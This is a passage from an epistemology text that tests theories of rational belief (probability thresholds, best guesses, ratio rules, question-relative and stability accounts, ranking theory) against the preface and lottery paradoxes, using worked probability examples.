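New evidence could also produce a suitable distribution. Suppose an extremely reliable fact-checker examined the 1,000-claim book and raised the probability that it has no errors to 0.99. With a threshold of 0.99, the author's beliefs would be closed, and the author would no longer believe that the book contains a mistake. Authors rarely have evidence like that, and the track record of Makinson's author suggests that the book does contain errors.

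Without the fact-checker, the 1,000-claim book comes as close as it could to failing the condition. It has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ complete descriptions, one for each way of dividing the claims into true and false. The description with no errors is far less probable than all the rest together, so there is no step there. Each description with one error is about 99 times less probable than the error-free one, but there are 1,000 of them. At almost every level, the descriptions with more errors are individually less probable but together more probable than any one description at that level. The only step comes at the end, where a description with 999 errors is more probable than the single description on which every claim is false. To use this step, the author would need a threshold with nearly 2,000 nines after the decimal point. The author's beliefs about the book would then be closed, and would consist of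 the belief that at least one of its 1,000 claims is true and whatever follows from it.

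## Testing belief in the most probable answer

The most-probable-answer view compares a claim's probability with those of its rivals rather than with a fixed threshold. On this view, a person should believe the most probable answer to a question, even if its probability is low. This might preserve closure, because the conjunction of all the claims in a long book, however improbable, can still be more probable than any other complete account of which claims are true.

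### How weak ordinary belief is

The case for the view begins with the words "believe" and "think". Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* that people need less evidence to believe something than to assert it, because they can believe things in which they have relatively little confidence, while assertion takes something closer to complete confidence. For example, "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure it will" is a sensible remark, but "It will rain, but I'm not sure it will" is strange.

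Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that there is no lower limit on how probable the believed answer must be. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, of which Ann holds ten and 990 other people hold one each. Someone who is asked who they think will win can reasonably say "Ann", although her chance is only 1 percent. For any probability above zero, there is a lottery in which the favourite has that chance. Pressure to name somebody does not seem to explain the answer, because people asked "Who are you sure will win?" are under the same pressure and happily answer "No one".

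His strongest example is a race between three horses, A, B and C. One expert tells you that their chances are 40, 35 and 25 percent. Another tells your friend that they are 45, 50 and 5 percent. You can reasonably think that A will win, but your friend can't, even though your friend is more confident in A. No threshold can explain this, because 45 percent meets any threshold that 40 percent meets. The example therefore also counts against Dorst's flexible thresholds, at least when the claim and the context stay the same. The relevant difference seems to be that A is the favourite on your expert's figures but not on your friend's.

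These are judgments about what sounds right, and most come from people with a theory to defend, but they seem easy to agree with. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes a race in which five horses have chances of winning of 40, 38, 18, 3 and 1 percent. He counts the first horse as a good guess and "one of the first three" as a fine one, but calls "the third or the fifth" terrible.

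### Weighing probability against informativeness

The main example in *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern 2021) is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Based on the choices of earlier applicants with the same offers, the chances are 38 percent for Yale, 30 for Harvard, 20 for Stanford and 12 for NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although its probability is 62 percent. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, although at 70 percent it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" at 68.

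Dorst and Mandelkern explain the pattern as a compromise between the two aims that William James described. A guesser wants to be right, but also wants to say something informative. They measure the informativeness of a guess by the share of the question's answers that it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its informativeness is 3/4. A false guess scores nothing, and a true one scores more the more it rules out. The expected score of a guess is

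P × J^I

where P is the probability of the guess, I is its informativeness, and J is a number, at least 1, that represents how much the guesser values being informative. This is a calculation of expected accuracy like the earlier ones, except that a true answer now earns more for being specific.

| Guess | P | I | Score if J = 1 | Score if J = 2 | Score if J = 5 | Score if J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
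| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Yale" beats "Yale or Harvard" when 0.38 × J^(3/4) is greater than 0.68 × J^(1/2). Dividing both sides by 0.38 × J^(1/2) gives J^(1/4) > 1.79, so J must be above 10.25. The best guess is "Yale or Harvard" when J is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" when J is between 1.67 and 2.80. When J is below 1.67, the guesser should say only that Latif will go to one of the four.

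"Not Yale" is never the best guess, whatever the value of J. It rules out one school, as does "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", but it is less probable, at 62 percent rather than 88. No guess that leaves out an answer while including a less probable one can be best either, because replacing the less probable answer with the more probable one would make the guess more probable and no less informative.

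Dorst and Mandelkern allow any value of J from 1 upwards, and think that people change it easily from one question to the next. They think that practical stakes alone do not determine it. If someone threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you will name a number, but you need not value specific answers any more than before. They suggest that people tend to pick a value at which one guess clearly stands out. If Yale and Harvard each had a 40 percent chance and Stanford and NYU each had 10 percent, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would be an odd guess, because Stanford is no more likely than NYU.

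Holguín's rule for rational thinking permits nearly the same guesses as Dorst and Mandelkern's. A person may choose how many answers to include in a guess, but a guess that includes one answer must include every other answer that is at least as probable. On his account, a person thinks whatever follows from their guess together with what they are sure of. Two people with identical credences can therefore think different things without either making a mistake. If one says "Yale" and the other says "I have no idea", Holguín takes the difference between them to be a matter of choice. The two rules differ when answers are equally probable. Dorst and Mandelkern let a person guess that a fair coin will land heads, while Holguín's rule requires the guess to include tails as well.

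Both views fit ordinary guessing very well, but it is less clear that a theory of belief should leave so much up to the believer. Holguín accepts the consequence and writes that if thinking is believing, just about every existing theory of belief is false.

### Closure within one question

Holguín gives an example in which closure seems to fail for a single premise. There is a 40 percent chance that James Bond is hiding in London, and a 20 percent chance for each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. If asked which city he is in, we would say we think it is London. If asked which country, we would say Germany, which has a 60 percent chance, even though we know that London is in the United Kingdom.

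According to Holguín, the question has changed. If we are asking which city Bond is in, we may think that he is in London and also that he is in the United Kingdom. If we are asking which country he is in, we may think that he is in Germany, but then we may not think that he is in London. Everything a person thinks in answer to one question follows from a single guess, so these thoughts are consistent and include everything that follows from them.

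A drawback of this view is that people must often fail to notice the change. Anyone who answered "London" and then, right after, "Germany" would seem to have their geography wrong. Holguín replies that people are bad at noticing such shifts with other words too. "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory, even though Ann can speak Finnish in the sense that she is able to learn it. This reply seems fair, and anyone who accepts both answers about Bond needs something like it.

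Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly give a more definite rule in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (2012). They defend rules for accepting uncertain claims that respect closure and avoid the lottery paradox, and they prove theorems against rules that ignore the question. On their ratio rule, as Goodman and Salow formulate it, a person chooses a number r, rules out every answer for which some other answer is more than r times as probable, and believes whatever is true on all the answers that remain. Hong uses the same kind of comparison in his own theory, with 10 as an illustrative figure. If the question is whether I am a brain in a vat, I can rule out that I am one when the alternative is more than ten times as probable, even though I am not certain that I am not.

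Closure holds because if two claims are both true on every remaining answer, so are their conjunction and anything that follows from it. The beliefs are also consistent, because the most probable answer always remains. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, every answer to "Which ticket will win?" is equally probable, so a person rules out none of them and does not believe of any ticket that it will lose. For the question "Will ticket 1 win?", "no" is 99 times as probable as "yes", so with a ratio of 10 the person believes that ticket 1 will lose.

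The ratio rule also does well on the historian's argument about the bishop, which has three premises. If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.99, the question of which are true has eight answers. "All three" has a probability of 0.97 and is 99 times as probable as any answer with one false premise. A historian who uses a ratio of 10 therefore believes all the premises and also the conclusion, which a historian with a threshold of 0.99 would not believe.

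People who learn that one of their beliefs is true keep all the others, as the fifth requirement demands. When the discovery rules out some answers to the question and leaves the rest as they were, this is because the belief was true on the most probable answer, so that answer survives. The surviving answers keep their relative probabilities, so any that were too improbable before still are.

### Believing what is almost certainly false

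The ratio rule compares answers two at a time and does not account for the combined probability of the rest. Suppose a rigged lottery gives ticket 1 a 1 percent chance of winning and each of 1,000 other tickets a 0.099 percent chance. Ticket 1 is just over ten times as likely to win as any other ticket. A person who follows the rule with a ratio of 10 therefore rules out all the others and believes that ticket 1 will win, although it has a 99 percent chance of losing.

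A higher ratio would prevent this particular belief, but a bigger lottery would bring the problem back. Suppose a person rules out k answers. Each is less than 1/r as probable as the best answer, so together they are less than k/r times as probable as the best one. It follows that the probability of what the person believes must be more than

r / (r + k)

With a ratio of 10 and 1,000 excluded answers, this guarantees a probability of only 0.0099, and the rigged lottery comes very close to that limit. To guarantee 0.99 for a question with this many answers, the ratio would have to be 99,000. If the person used the same ratio for yes-or-no questions, they could believe that it will rain only if rain was 99,000 times as probable as no rain. The ratio could instead rise with the number of answers, but that would amount to setting a minimum probability, which would be simpler to require directly.

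Goodman and Salow make the same point with a deck of cards. There is a 90 percent chance that the deck is fair, with 52 different cards, and a 10 percent chance that it is a trick deck containing only aces of spades. You are about to draw a card, and the question is whether the deck is fair and, if so, which card you will draw. One answer is that it is the trick deck, which has a probability of 0.1. The other 52 answers each name a card drawn from the fair deck, and each has a probability of 0.9/52, or about 0.017. The first answer is almost six times as probable as any of the others. With a ratio of 5, you should therefore believe that you have the trick deck, even though you are 90 percent confident that you don't. For a ratio of 10, a fair deck with 91 different cards produces the same result.

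Lin and Kelly could recommend a coarser question. If the question is only whether the deck is fair, "yes" is nine times as probable as "no", and with a ratio of 5 you believe that it is fair. Goodman and Salow object that coarser questions often undermine the rule's orderly treatment of new evidence. The attractive results about how beliefs change depend largely on the condition that new evidence alters the relative probability of two answers only by eliminating one of them. The coarser question does not meet this condition. If you draw the ace of spades, the trick deck becomes almost six times as probable as the fair one, and you go from believing that the deck is fair to believing that it is not, even though the draw was compatible with everything you believed.

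That change of mind seems reasonable, since an ace of spades is good evidence for the trick deck. So the objection counts more against the general principles than against what the rule recommends here. A second example is harder for the rule to handle. Your deck has a 1 in 5 chance of being fair, and the other 4 chances in 5 are spread evenly over 52 trick decks, each made up of 52 copies of a single card. Suppose the question is which of the 53 decks you have, and the ratio is 3. The fair deck is 13 times as probable as any trick deck, so you believe that you have the fair one. Now you draw a card, say the seven of hearts. The deck made up of sevens of hearts is then four times as probable as the fair deck, so you believe that you have a trick deck. Any other card would have had the same effect, so you can predict before you draw that you will reverse your belief.

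Asking a coarser question also does little to help with the rigged lottery, because "Who will win?" is the natural question to ask about a lottery and does not draw needlessly fine distinctions. The ratio rule works better when the probabilities fall steadily, as they do for the St. Petersburg coin, but it cannot guarantee that a belief is probable.

### The preface case

The book of 1,000 independent claims is an even more extreme example. The most probable answer to the question "Which claims are true?" is that all of them are. Its probability is only about 0.00004, but that is still 99 times the probability of any answer on which exactly one claim is false. With a ratio of 10, the author rules out every other answer and believes that the book contains no errors. The figure of 99 does not depend on the book's length, so the author of a book with 10,000 such claims would also believe all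 of them, although the probability that they are all true is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

Raising the ratio to 99 or more does not help, because the author can then no longer rule out the answers on which exactly one claim is false. Relative to this question, the author therefore does not believe any individual claim. With a ratio of 100, the author believes that the book has at most one error, which is still almost certainly false (its probability is about 0.0005). For the author's beliefs to have a probability of at least 0.99, they would have to allow for up to 18 errors, which would require a ratio of nearly 10³⁶.

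Dorst and Mandelkern's formula behaves differently because it gives some weight to the probability of the whole guess. The great majority of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answers have around 500 errors, so a guess can rule out nearly all of them and still be very likely to be true. If J is 10, the best guess is that the book has no more than 148 errors, and a more specific guess would be only slightly more informative. "There are no errors" becomes the best guess only if J is at least (100/99)^N, where N is the number of answers, 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This value has more than 10²⁹⁸ digits. The theory permits it, but no person could plausibly care that much about being specific. In practice, a writer who follows the theory will not claim that the book is perfect, but will not believe any particular claim in it either.

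None of these rules allows the author to answer this question modestly, by believing that the book has at least one error. The most probable answer is that the book has no errors, so every permissible guess has to include that answer. The author may believe that the book has no errors, or at most one, or at most 148, but not that it has at least one, even though this is almost certainly true. "There is at least one error" is therefore the counterpart of "not Yale".

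The natural defence is that what the author believes depends on the question. If the question is whether the book contains an error, the author believes that it does. If the question is how many errors it contains, the most probable answer is ten, and with a ratio of 10 the author believes that the number is between 4 and 16. That belief has a probability of 0.96 and implies at least one error. If the question is whether the claim on page 17 is true, the author believes that it is. The author can therefore hold each of the thousand and one beliefs in Makinson's puzzle, though not all in answer to the same question. Holguín treats Kyburg's lottery the same way.

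A defender can add that the belief in an error-free book is only a best guess. Suppose the author has to mark every claim in the book as true or false, and wins a prize for a perfect score. The author should mark them all as true, because marking one as false would make a perfect score 99 times less likely. Nobody would call the author arrogant for answering this way.

This is a good account of how to fill in the form but a poor one of what the author believes. The argument for weak belief relied on what people naturally say. As Holguín points out, people who know the odds will say "I think Ann will win" even if nobody has asked them. But an author who expects ten errors does not say "I think there are no mistakes in my book", whether or not anybody asks. Perhaps the sentence itself raises the yes-or-no question of whether there are any mistakes, and so cannot express the author's belief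 about the finer question. But then ordinary speech, which was the main evidence for the view, no longer supports attributing that belief to the author. Without that support, it is hard to see why anyone should accept a belief with a probability of 0.00004, or a rule that forbids the near-certain belief that there is a mistake somewhere.

### Whether there are two kinds of belief

The two sides may be talking about different attitudes. Goodman and Salow, who require every belief to reach a minimum probability, prefer not to treat Holguín's view as a competitor. They take him to be describing a weaker attitude, one with a looser connection to knowledge. Holguín leaves room for this reading. He says that if believing is just thinking, then belief is not the attitude people have to the claims they assert or rely on in their reasoning. He suggests that epistemologists may have been studying a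 different attitude all along, namely being sure.

Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, develop the distinction between thinking something and being sure of it. People can be sure of their own names and where they were born even if some possible experience would change their minds. They also think many things without being sure of them, such as that it will rain this month. The two attitudes affect how a person should act in quite different ways. Someone who thinks that a horse with a 10 percent chance will win should still refuse an even bet on it, as Holguín notes, but would have no reason to refuse if they treated the horse's victory as settled.

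*Strong belief is ordinary* argues that the strong attitude is part of everyday talk, not something philosophers invented to save their theories. Hawthorne and colleagues rely partly on two linguistic tests to argue that belief is weak. One is neg-raising, the tendency to hear "I don't think it will rain" as "I think it won't". The paper replies that several other everyday English expressions for attributing belief fail both tests. So even if "believe" and "think" refer to a weak attitude, English speakers also have ordinary ways of talking about a stronger one.

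Silva, in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, proposes instead that thinking, believing and being sure are all thresholds of conviction, so that they differ in degree. Holguín's horse race is a problem for any single scale that follows credence, because the person who was more confident in horse A was the one who should not think it would win. To fit this case, conviction would have to be able to fall while confidence rises. It seems more natural to say that thinking depends on a comparison with rival answers, and that being sure does not depend on this, or at least not on this alone.

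Distinguishing between thinking something and being sure of it removes much of the disagreement about lotteries and law schools. Someone can think that Latif will go to Yale without being sure of it, and it is reasonable to require a minimum probability for being sure even if not for thinking. The distinction helps much less with the preface paradox, because Makinson's author asserts the claims in the book rather than offering them as best guesses.

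The puzzle therefore returns for the stronger attitude of being sure. In the everyday sense in which people are sure of where they were born, a careful historian may well be sure of each claim in a book and also, after enough letters from readers, sure that the book contains a mistake. If being sure followed the ratio rule, the historian could be sure that a book with ten expected errors had none, and nobody could defend that as a mere guess. Any correct rule for strong belief must take account of the total probability of the surviving answers.

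## Testing belief that is closed and probable, relative to a question

A simple way to take account of the total is to list the answers from most to least probable and stop once their combined probability is high enough for belief. Hong arrived at a version of this rule, as did Goodman and Salow independently. A person who follows it believes whatever is true on every answer in the list. Closure therefore holds for any one question, and no belief falls below the minimum probability. The threshold view could not guarantee closure for a long book, and the ratio rule could not guarantee a minimum probability.

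### Two versions of the rule

Goodman and Salow look at each answer and add up the probabilities of all the answers that are more probable than it. The answer stays open if

total probability of the more probable answers < t

where t is the minimum probability for belief. If the total is t or more, the person excludes the answer. The most probable answer always stays open, because its total is zero, and equally probable answers stay open or drop out together. The result resembles a statistician's credible interval, a range of values chosen to contain a set share of the probability.

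Hong combines the minimum probability with the ratio rule's comparison between answers. His procedure has three steps:

1. List the most probable answer, or answers if several tie.
2. Add every answer that is within a factor of ten of the most probable one.
3. If the total has not passed about 0.91, find the most probable answer not yet on the list and add it, together with every other remaining answer within a factor of ten of it. Repeat until the total passes 0.91.

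The minimum of 0.91 comes from the factor of ten, since "yes" is more than ten times as probable as "no" when its probability is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A lower minimum would have odd results. Suppose there is a 51 percent chance of rain and many other kinds of weather share the remaining 49 percent. If the minimum were 0.5, a person could believe that it was raining when the question was what the weather was like, but not when the question was whether it was raining.

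Suppose a librarian wants to know which of five scribes copied each of three manuscripts, and uses a minimum of 0.91 for both versions.

| | Manuscript 1 | Manuscript 2 | Manuscript 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Scribe B | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Scribe C | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Scribe D | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Scribe E | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Open for Goodman and Salow | A, B | A, B | A, B |
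| Open for Hong | A, B | A, B, C | all five |

For manuscript 1, the answers more probable than B have a total probability of 0.70, so B stays open. The answers more probable than C total 0.92, so C is ruled out, along with D and E. Hong's procedure gives the same list, because B is at least a tenth as probable as A, C is not, and the combined probability of A and B exceeds 0.91.

For manuscript 2, A is only about eight times as probable as C, so Hong keeps C while Goodman and Salow exclude it. The difference is greater for manuscript 3. A is just over ten times as probable as B, so Hong's list at first contains only A, with a probability of 0.85. That is too low, so the librarian must add B, and then also C, D and E, because each is within a factor of ten of B. The librarian ends up with no belief about which of the five it was, despite being 93 percent confident that it was A or B.

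With the same minimum, Hong's list is never shorter than Goodman and Salow's, because he also works down from the top and cannot stop sooner. His caution about manuscript 2 seems sensible, but the result for manuscript 3 looks like a side effect of adding answers in groups.

### What the preface writer believes

The book again contains 1,000 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and the minimum is still 0.91. If the question is whether claim 1 is true, the author excludes "no" and believes claim 1. The author then has no belief about claim 2, because the remaining answer, "claim 1 is true", leaves open whether claim 2 is true. If the question is instead whether claim 2 is true, the author believes claim 2, and the same goes for every other claim in the book.

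No question lets the author believe all 1,000 claims together, because their conjunction has a probability of only 0.00004. The author can believe at most nine together, since 0.99⁹ is about 0.914, which is high enough for belief, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, which is not. If the question is which of claims 1 to 10 are true, the author cannot rule out any of the ten answers on which exactly one is false, and so believes only that at most one of them is false. Adding a tenth claim to a question about nine therefore stops the author from believing any of the nine.

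The limit is on independent risks of error, not on the number of claims. An author whose claims were independent and each had a probability of 0.9999 could believe roughly 950 of them together. If 100 claims were all true if a single archive was sound and all false otherwise, and the archive was 99 percent likely to be sound, the author could believe all 100.

What the author of the 1,000-claim book believes varies a great deal with the question:

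| Question | Belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Is claim 1 true? | Claim 1 is true | 0.99 |
| Does the book contain an error? | It does | 0.99996 |
| Are claims 1 to 9 all true, and is there an error in the rest? | Yes to both | 0.913 |
| How many errors are there? | Between 5 and 15 | 0.92 |
| Exactly which claims are true? | At most 14 are false | 0.92 |

These results are for Goodman and Salow's version. Hong's version gives the same results except for the number of errors, which ranges from 4 to 16.

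Closure and modesty are compatible here. In answer to the second question, an author who believes that the book contains an error does not also believe every claim in it, so no contradiction follows. In answer to the third question, the author believes nine of the claims and also that there is an error elsewhere.

The last row is less satisfactory. As on the most-probable-answer view, the author has to keep open the possibility that every claim is true, and so cannot believe that the book contains an error. The author can no longer believe that the book is perfect, which is an improvement. But "Which of these claims are true?" is an ordinary question to ask about a book, so the remaining problem is hard to dismiss.

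### The price of the solution

Kyburg and Christensen respond to Makinson's puzzle by giving up consistency, and others give up modesty. Hong instead rejects the assumption that the author rationally believes all the claims in the book. He thinks people tend to stipulate this without argument, and he holds that the author rationally believes only a few of the claims in any one context.

It sounds drastic to deny that a careful historian believes every claim in her book. Hong's reply for the parallel case of knowledge also applies to belief. "Every reporter went to a local bar" usually means that each reporter went to a bar near them, not that they all went to bars in the same neighbourhood. Similarly, "The author believes every claim in the book" can mean that the author believes each claim relative to the question whether that claim is true, and on this reading the sentence is true. It is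 false only if it means that the author believes all the claims relative to a single question.

Varying the threshold with context, rather than varying the question, would not have the same effect, because closure fails for a long book at every plausible threshold low enough for the author to believe each claim.

It is harder to say how useful closure is when it holds only within a question. In the argument about the bishop, a historian who requires a probability of at least 0.91 for belief can ask which of the three premises are true, and believe all three and the conclusion. If the minimum is 0.99, the historian can believe each premise when considering it alone, but when considering all three together believes only that at most one is false.

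On the threshold view, the same historian believed the premises but not the conclusion. Under the question-relative rule, the historian believes neither, and so can no longer endorse an argument while refusing its conclusion. This is an improvement, but arguments often combine results that people reached separately, and the historian still needs credences to tell whether those results can be believed together.

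### Believing that most of the claims are true

Leitgeb (2014), in *Lecture 3*, keeps closure by reinterpreting what an author asserts by publishing a book. He compares the book to a database of experimental results. The laboratory's members expect some outliers, so they do not believe that every entry is correct. By publishing the database, they assert only that the vast majority are. Likewise, he argues, the author of a long book asserts, and believes, that at least m of its n claims are true, for some high enough m that depends on the context.

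If m is 980, the probability that at least 980 of the 1,000 claims are true is about 0.998. The author can consistently also believe that at least one is false, and the probability that both beliefs are true is still about 0.998. Leitgeb holds that someone who asserts only a few claims expresses belief in the claims themselves.

This plausibly describes the author's attitude to the book as a whole, but the comparison with a database is imperfect. A reader who quotes a sentence from page 17 takes the author to have asserted it, and the author could not easily answer, "I only said that most of the book was true." Leitgeb can say that the context changes when a reader singles out one sentence. His view then relies on much the same shift as Hong's, though it better describes what the author believes before anyone asks about page 17. Cevolani (2016) instead introduces a notion of fallible belief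 on which the author is rationally entitled to believe the contents of the book.

### Belief that survives new evidence

Leitgeb's reply is part of a broader theory that belief is stably high credence. A claim is stable if it would remain more likely than not after any discovery compatible with it. (Leitgeb also allows stricter standards.) On this theory, a person's beliefs consist of one stable claim and everything that follows from it.

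In one of his examples, someone has murdered Lord Russell. The probability that the butler did it is 0.6, the cook 0.3 and the gardener 0.1. The belief "It was the butler or the cook" is stable. Learning that the butler is innocent would lower its probability more than any other discovery compatible with it, and even then the cook would be guilty with a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. In general, a list of answers is stable when each answer on it is more probable than all the excluded answers combined. The same condition determined when the threshold view's beliefs were closed.

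Goodman and Salow point out that Leitgeb's theory can be seen as their own with this extra constraint. The most specific stable answer to the question of how many errors the 1,000-claim book contains is between 1 and 22, which has a probability of about 0.9997. This fits Leitgeb's account of the preface very well, since the book's author believes both that there is an error and that the great majority of the claims are true.

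Stability also prevents an oddity of the question-relative rule. On Goodman and Salow's version, the author believes that there are between 5 and 15 errors, which has a probability of 0.92, but does not believe that the number of errors is something other than 15, which has a probability of 0.97. If the author could win the same prize by betting on either claim, the author should bet on the one they don't believe. When beliefs are stable, no unbelieved answer or combination of answers is more probable than a believed one. Leitgeb uses a similar connection with choice to argue for his theory. He proves that closed and consistent beliefs must be stable if they agree with expected value in choices where every outcome is either a success or a failure.

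The drawback is that adding irrelevant details to the question can make a person lose stable beliefs. Suppose a historian is 99 percent confident that a treaty dates from 1340. If the question is only whether it does, the belief is stable. Now suppose the question also covers how seven tosses of a fair coin will land. The answer "1340" splits into 128 answers, each with a probability of about 0.008 (0.99/128). The possibility that the date is wrong still has a total probability of 0.01, which is more than any of these, so excluding it would violate stability, and the historian can no longer believe the date. Under the question-relative rule, with a minimum of 0.91, the historian keeps the belief, because the 128 answers total 0.99 and each is more probable than any answer on which the date is wrong.

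Real questions often combine independent matters, and each addition makes stability harder to achieve. This counts against a reply Leitgeb could make, that no sensible context combines a treaty with seven coin tosses. Goodman and Salow object that the stability requirement places implausible limits on what people can believe, and refer to Rott's *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* (2017) for further discussion. In *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* (2015), Staffel also argues against identifying rational belief with stably high credence, though she recognises that the idea is attractive because it reconciles consistent beliefs, probabilistic credences and the thought that people believe what they are sufficiently confident in.

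### Ranks of disbelief

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory secures closure without basing belief on probability. *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) explains that in this theory a person gives each claim a rank of disbelief. A rank of 0 means the person does not disbelieve the claim, higher whole numbers mean stronger disbelief, and infinity means the person considers the claim impossible. To believe a claim is to disbelieve its negation. A claim and its negation cannot both have ranks above 0, and the rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B.

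Closure follows from the rule for "or". Suppose "claim 1 is false" has rank 2 and "claim 2 is false" has rank 3. Then "claim 1 or claim 2 is false" has rank 2, the lower of the two. The person disbelieves that either is false, and so believes that both are true. The same holds for any number of claims, because the lowest of several ranks above 0 is also above 0.

For the same reason, the theory does badly on the preface case. If the author believes each of the 1,000 claims, the falsity of each has a rank above 0. "At least one claim is false" gets the lowest of these ranks, so the author disbelieves it too. Ranks of disbelief don't add up the way small probabilities of error do, and a longer book never gives the author more reason for modesty. To be modest, the author would have to give rank 0 to the falsity of at least one claim. If there is no reason to single out any claim, the author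 must do this for all of them and so believe none.

Ordinary disbelief does not seem to follow Spohn's rule for "or" either. In six experiments, Go and Anderson asked people to assign ranks of disbelief to claims about subjects such as personal experience and chance devices. Participants respected the rule for negation in every task except a lottery, but for "A or B" they averaged the ranks of A and B instead of taking the lower one. These results weaken any claim that Spohn's theory describes how people actually believe, but they do not refute the theory, because it concerns how people ought to believe.

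### What fixes the question

Any theory that makes belief depend on a question needs an account of which question counts. Goodman and Salow call this an urgent problem for further research. In their later paper, they suggest that it is typically the question under discussion in the conversation where someone describes the person's beliefs. The author in the preface paradox need not take part in that conversation, which could be between two reviewers talking about her while she is asleep.

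The choice of question can greatly affect what you can believe. Suppose you are about to flip a fair coin 100 times. The question "What will happen?" could mean how many heads there will be or what the exact sequence will be. If it means how many heads, you can believe that there will be no more than 90. If it means the exact sequence, all the answers are equally probable and you cannot believe anything about the result.

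A broad question tends to give a person more beliefs about its own subject and fewer about everything else. Goodman and Salow imagine ten people who each flip a fair coin until it lands heads. Suppose that a person's beliefs, taken together, must have a probability of at least 0.75. Someone who asks how many tails there will be in total then believes the number will be between 5 and 14. Someone who asks how many rounds the experiment will take believes it will take between 3 and 6. The second person's beliefs leave open anything from 2 to 50 tails, because all the answers to their question concern the length of the experiment.

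If the meaning of "believes" shifts with the question, the author's state of mind need not change when reviewers move from one page to the whole book. Hong compares "believes" to context-sensitive words such as "tall". A friend who is six feet tall may count as tall in one place and not in another. The comparison helps, but people do not seem to notice the shift with "believes" as easily as they do with "tall". A reviewer who has just said that the author expects errors would not then deny that she believes the treaty dates from 1340.

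Goodman and Salow can answer that mentioning the treaty changes the question. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because whenever the rule gives the wrong result for one question, a defender can propose that the conversation was about another. The theory would be stronger if it could predict the question before anyone knew which beliefs it was supposed to produce.

Leitgeb, who likewise makes belief depend on context, thinks that a context typically lasts for a single decision, line of reasoning or conversation. He explains longer projects by acceptance, which is taking something as a premise and acting on it, whether or not one believes it. A historian who relies on a date through two years of writing may therefore accept it without believing it for much of that time. This view is coherent, but most people would say that she believed it all along.

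### Beliefs that depend on a yes-or-no question

In Kyburg's lottery, the question-relative rule gives the same result as the ratio rule. A person believes that ticket 1 will lose when asking whether it will lose, but not when asking which ticket will win. For a yes-or-no question, belief requires only high probability.

The rule is therefore close to the threshold view. If both use the same minimum probability, any claim that a person believes relative to some question reaches the threshold, and any claim that reaches the threshold is believed relative to the question whether it is true. If we collect everything the author believes relative to one question or another, we get exactly the beliefs that the threshold view attributes to the author, including all 1,000 claims and the preface. The two theories disagree only about which of these beliefs the author holds together.

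One could try to separate the preface and lottery cases further by denying that belief is ever relative to a yes-or-no question. Goodman and Salow mention this possibility for knowledge, since relative to such a question a person could know something merely because it was true and highly probable. The solution to the preface case would survive. Relative to the question "When did the Battle of Hastings take place?", the author can still believe that it took place in 1066, provided that year is probable enough. This restriction would also help explain why people treat books and lotteries differently, because the natural question about a lottery is which ticket will win. But people also ask whether it is raining or whether the dog is outside, and a theory of belief should not stop them from believing the answer.

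### The entrant with 999 tickets

Goodman and Salow found another problem with their own version. Suppose Alice holds 999 tickets in a lottery and each of a million other people holds 1,000. The question is who will win, and the minimum probability is 0.99. Every other entrant is slightly more likely to win than Alice, and together they have almost all the probability, so a person following the rule believes that Alice will lose. The others are equally likely to win, so the rule excludes none of them. If we add Bob, who holds 1,001 tickets, the person believes that Alice will lose but does not believe that Bob will, although their chances are almost identical.

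Their proposed repair adds a comparison with the most probable answer. To exclude an answer, a person must also find that

1 − (probability of the answer ÷ probability of the most probable answer) ≥ t

With t at 0.99, the repaired rule can exclude an answer only if the most probable answer is at least 100 times as probable. Alice is nowhere near that far behind, so she stays open. Hong's version never excluded her, because she is within a factor of ten of the others. Like any rule with a cut-off, the repaired rule treats some nearly equal entrants differently. If the leading entrants hold 1,000 tickets each, it can exclude someone with ten tickets but not someone with eleven. But both are far behind the leaders.

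Goodman and Salow prefer the repaired rule, and leave it out of their main discussion only for simplicity. It also does better on the librarian's manuscripts. With a minimum of 0.91, the librarian can exclude a scribe only if the most probable scribe is about eleven times as probable. Scribe C therefore remains a possibility for manuscript 2, as on Hong's version. The librarian can still believe that the scribe of manuscript 3 was A or B, because the repaired rule considers each remaining scribe separately instead of adding their probabilities together.

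## Testing knowledge on the preface case

Makinson's author holds a thousand and one beliefs that cannot all be true. Nobody can know all of them, because whatever a person knows is true. An author can also say, "I believe every claim in this book, but I'm not so arrogant as to think it has no errors," and sound humble. Hong observes that the same remark is bizarre if "know" replaces "believe." A preface paradox for knowledge therefore needs a different story.

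### Xin and the single error

Hong imagines an author, Xin, whose book contains 1,000 independent claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, so she expects about ten errors. A completely reliable source (God, in Hong's telling) then tells her that exactly one claim is false. The false claim is claim 1,000, but the source doesn't tell her which one it is. Xin is delighted because the book is much more accurate than she expected.

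Suppose Xin knows each of the 999 true claims, and now also knows that exactly one of the 1,000 is false. By closure, she can deduce that claim 1,000 is the false one without checking anything. This is absurd, because she has as much reason to believe claim 1,000 as any other claim, and could just as easily start from claims 2 to 1,000 and deduce that claim 1 is false. Of the thousand such deductions, only one has premises that are all true, and she cannot tell which.

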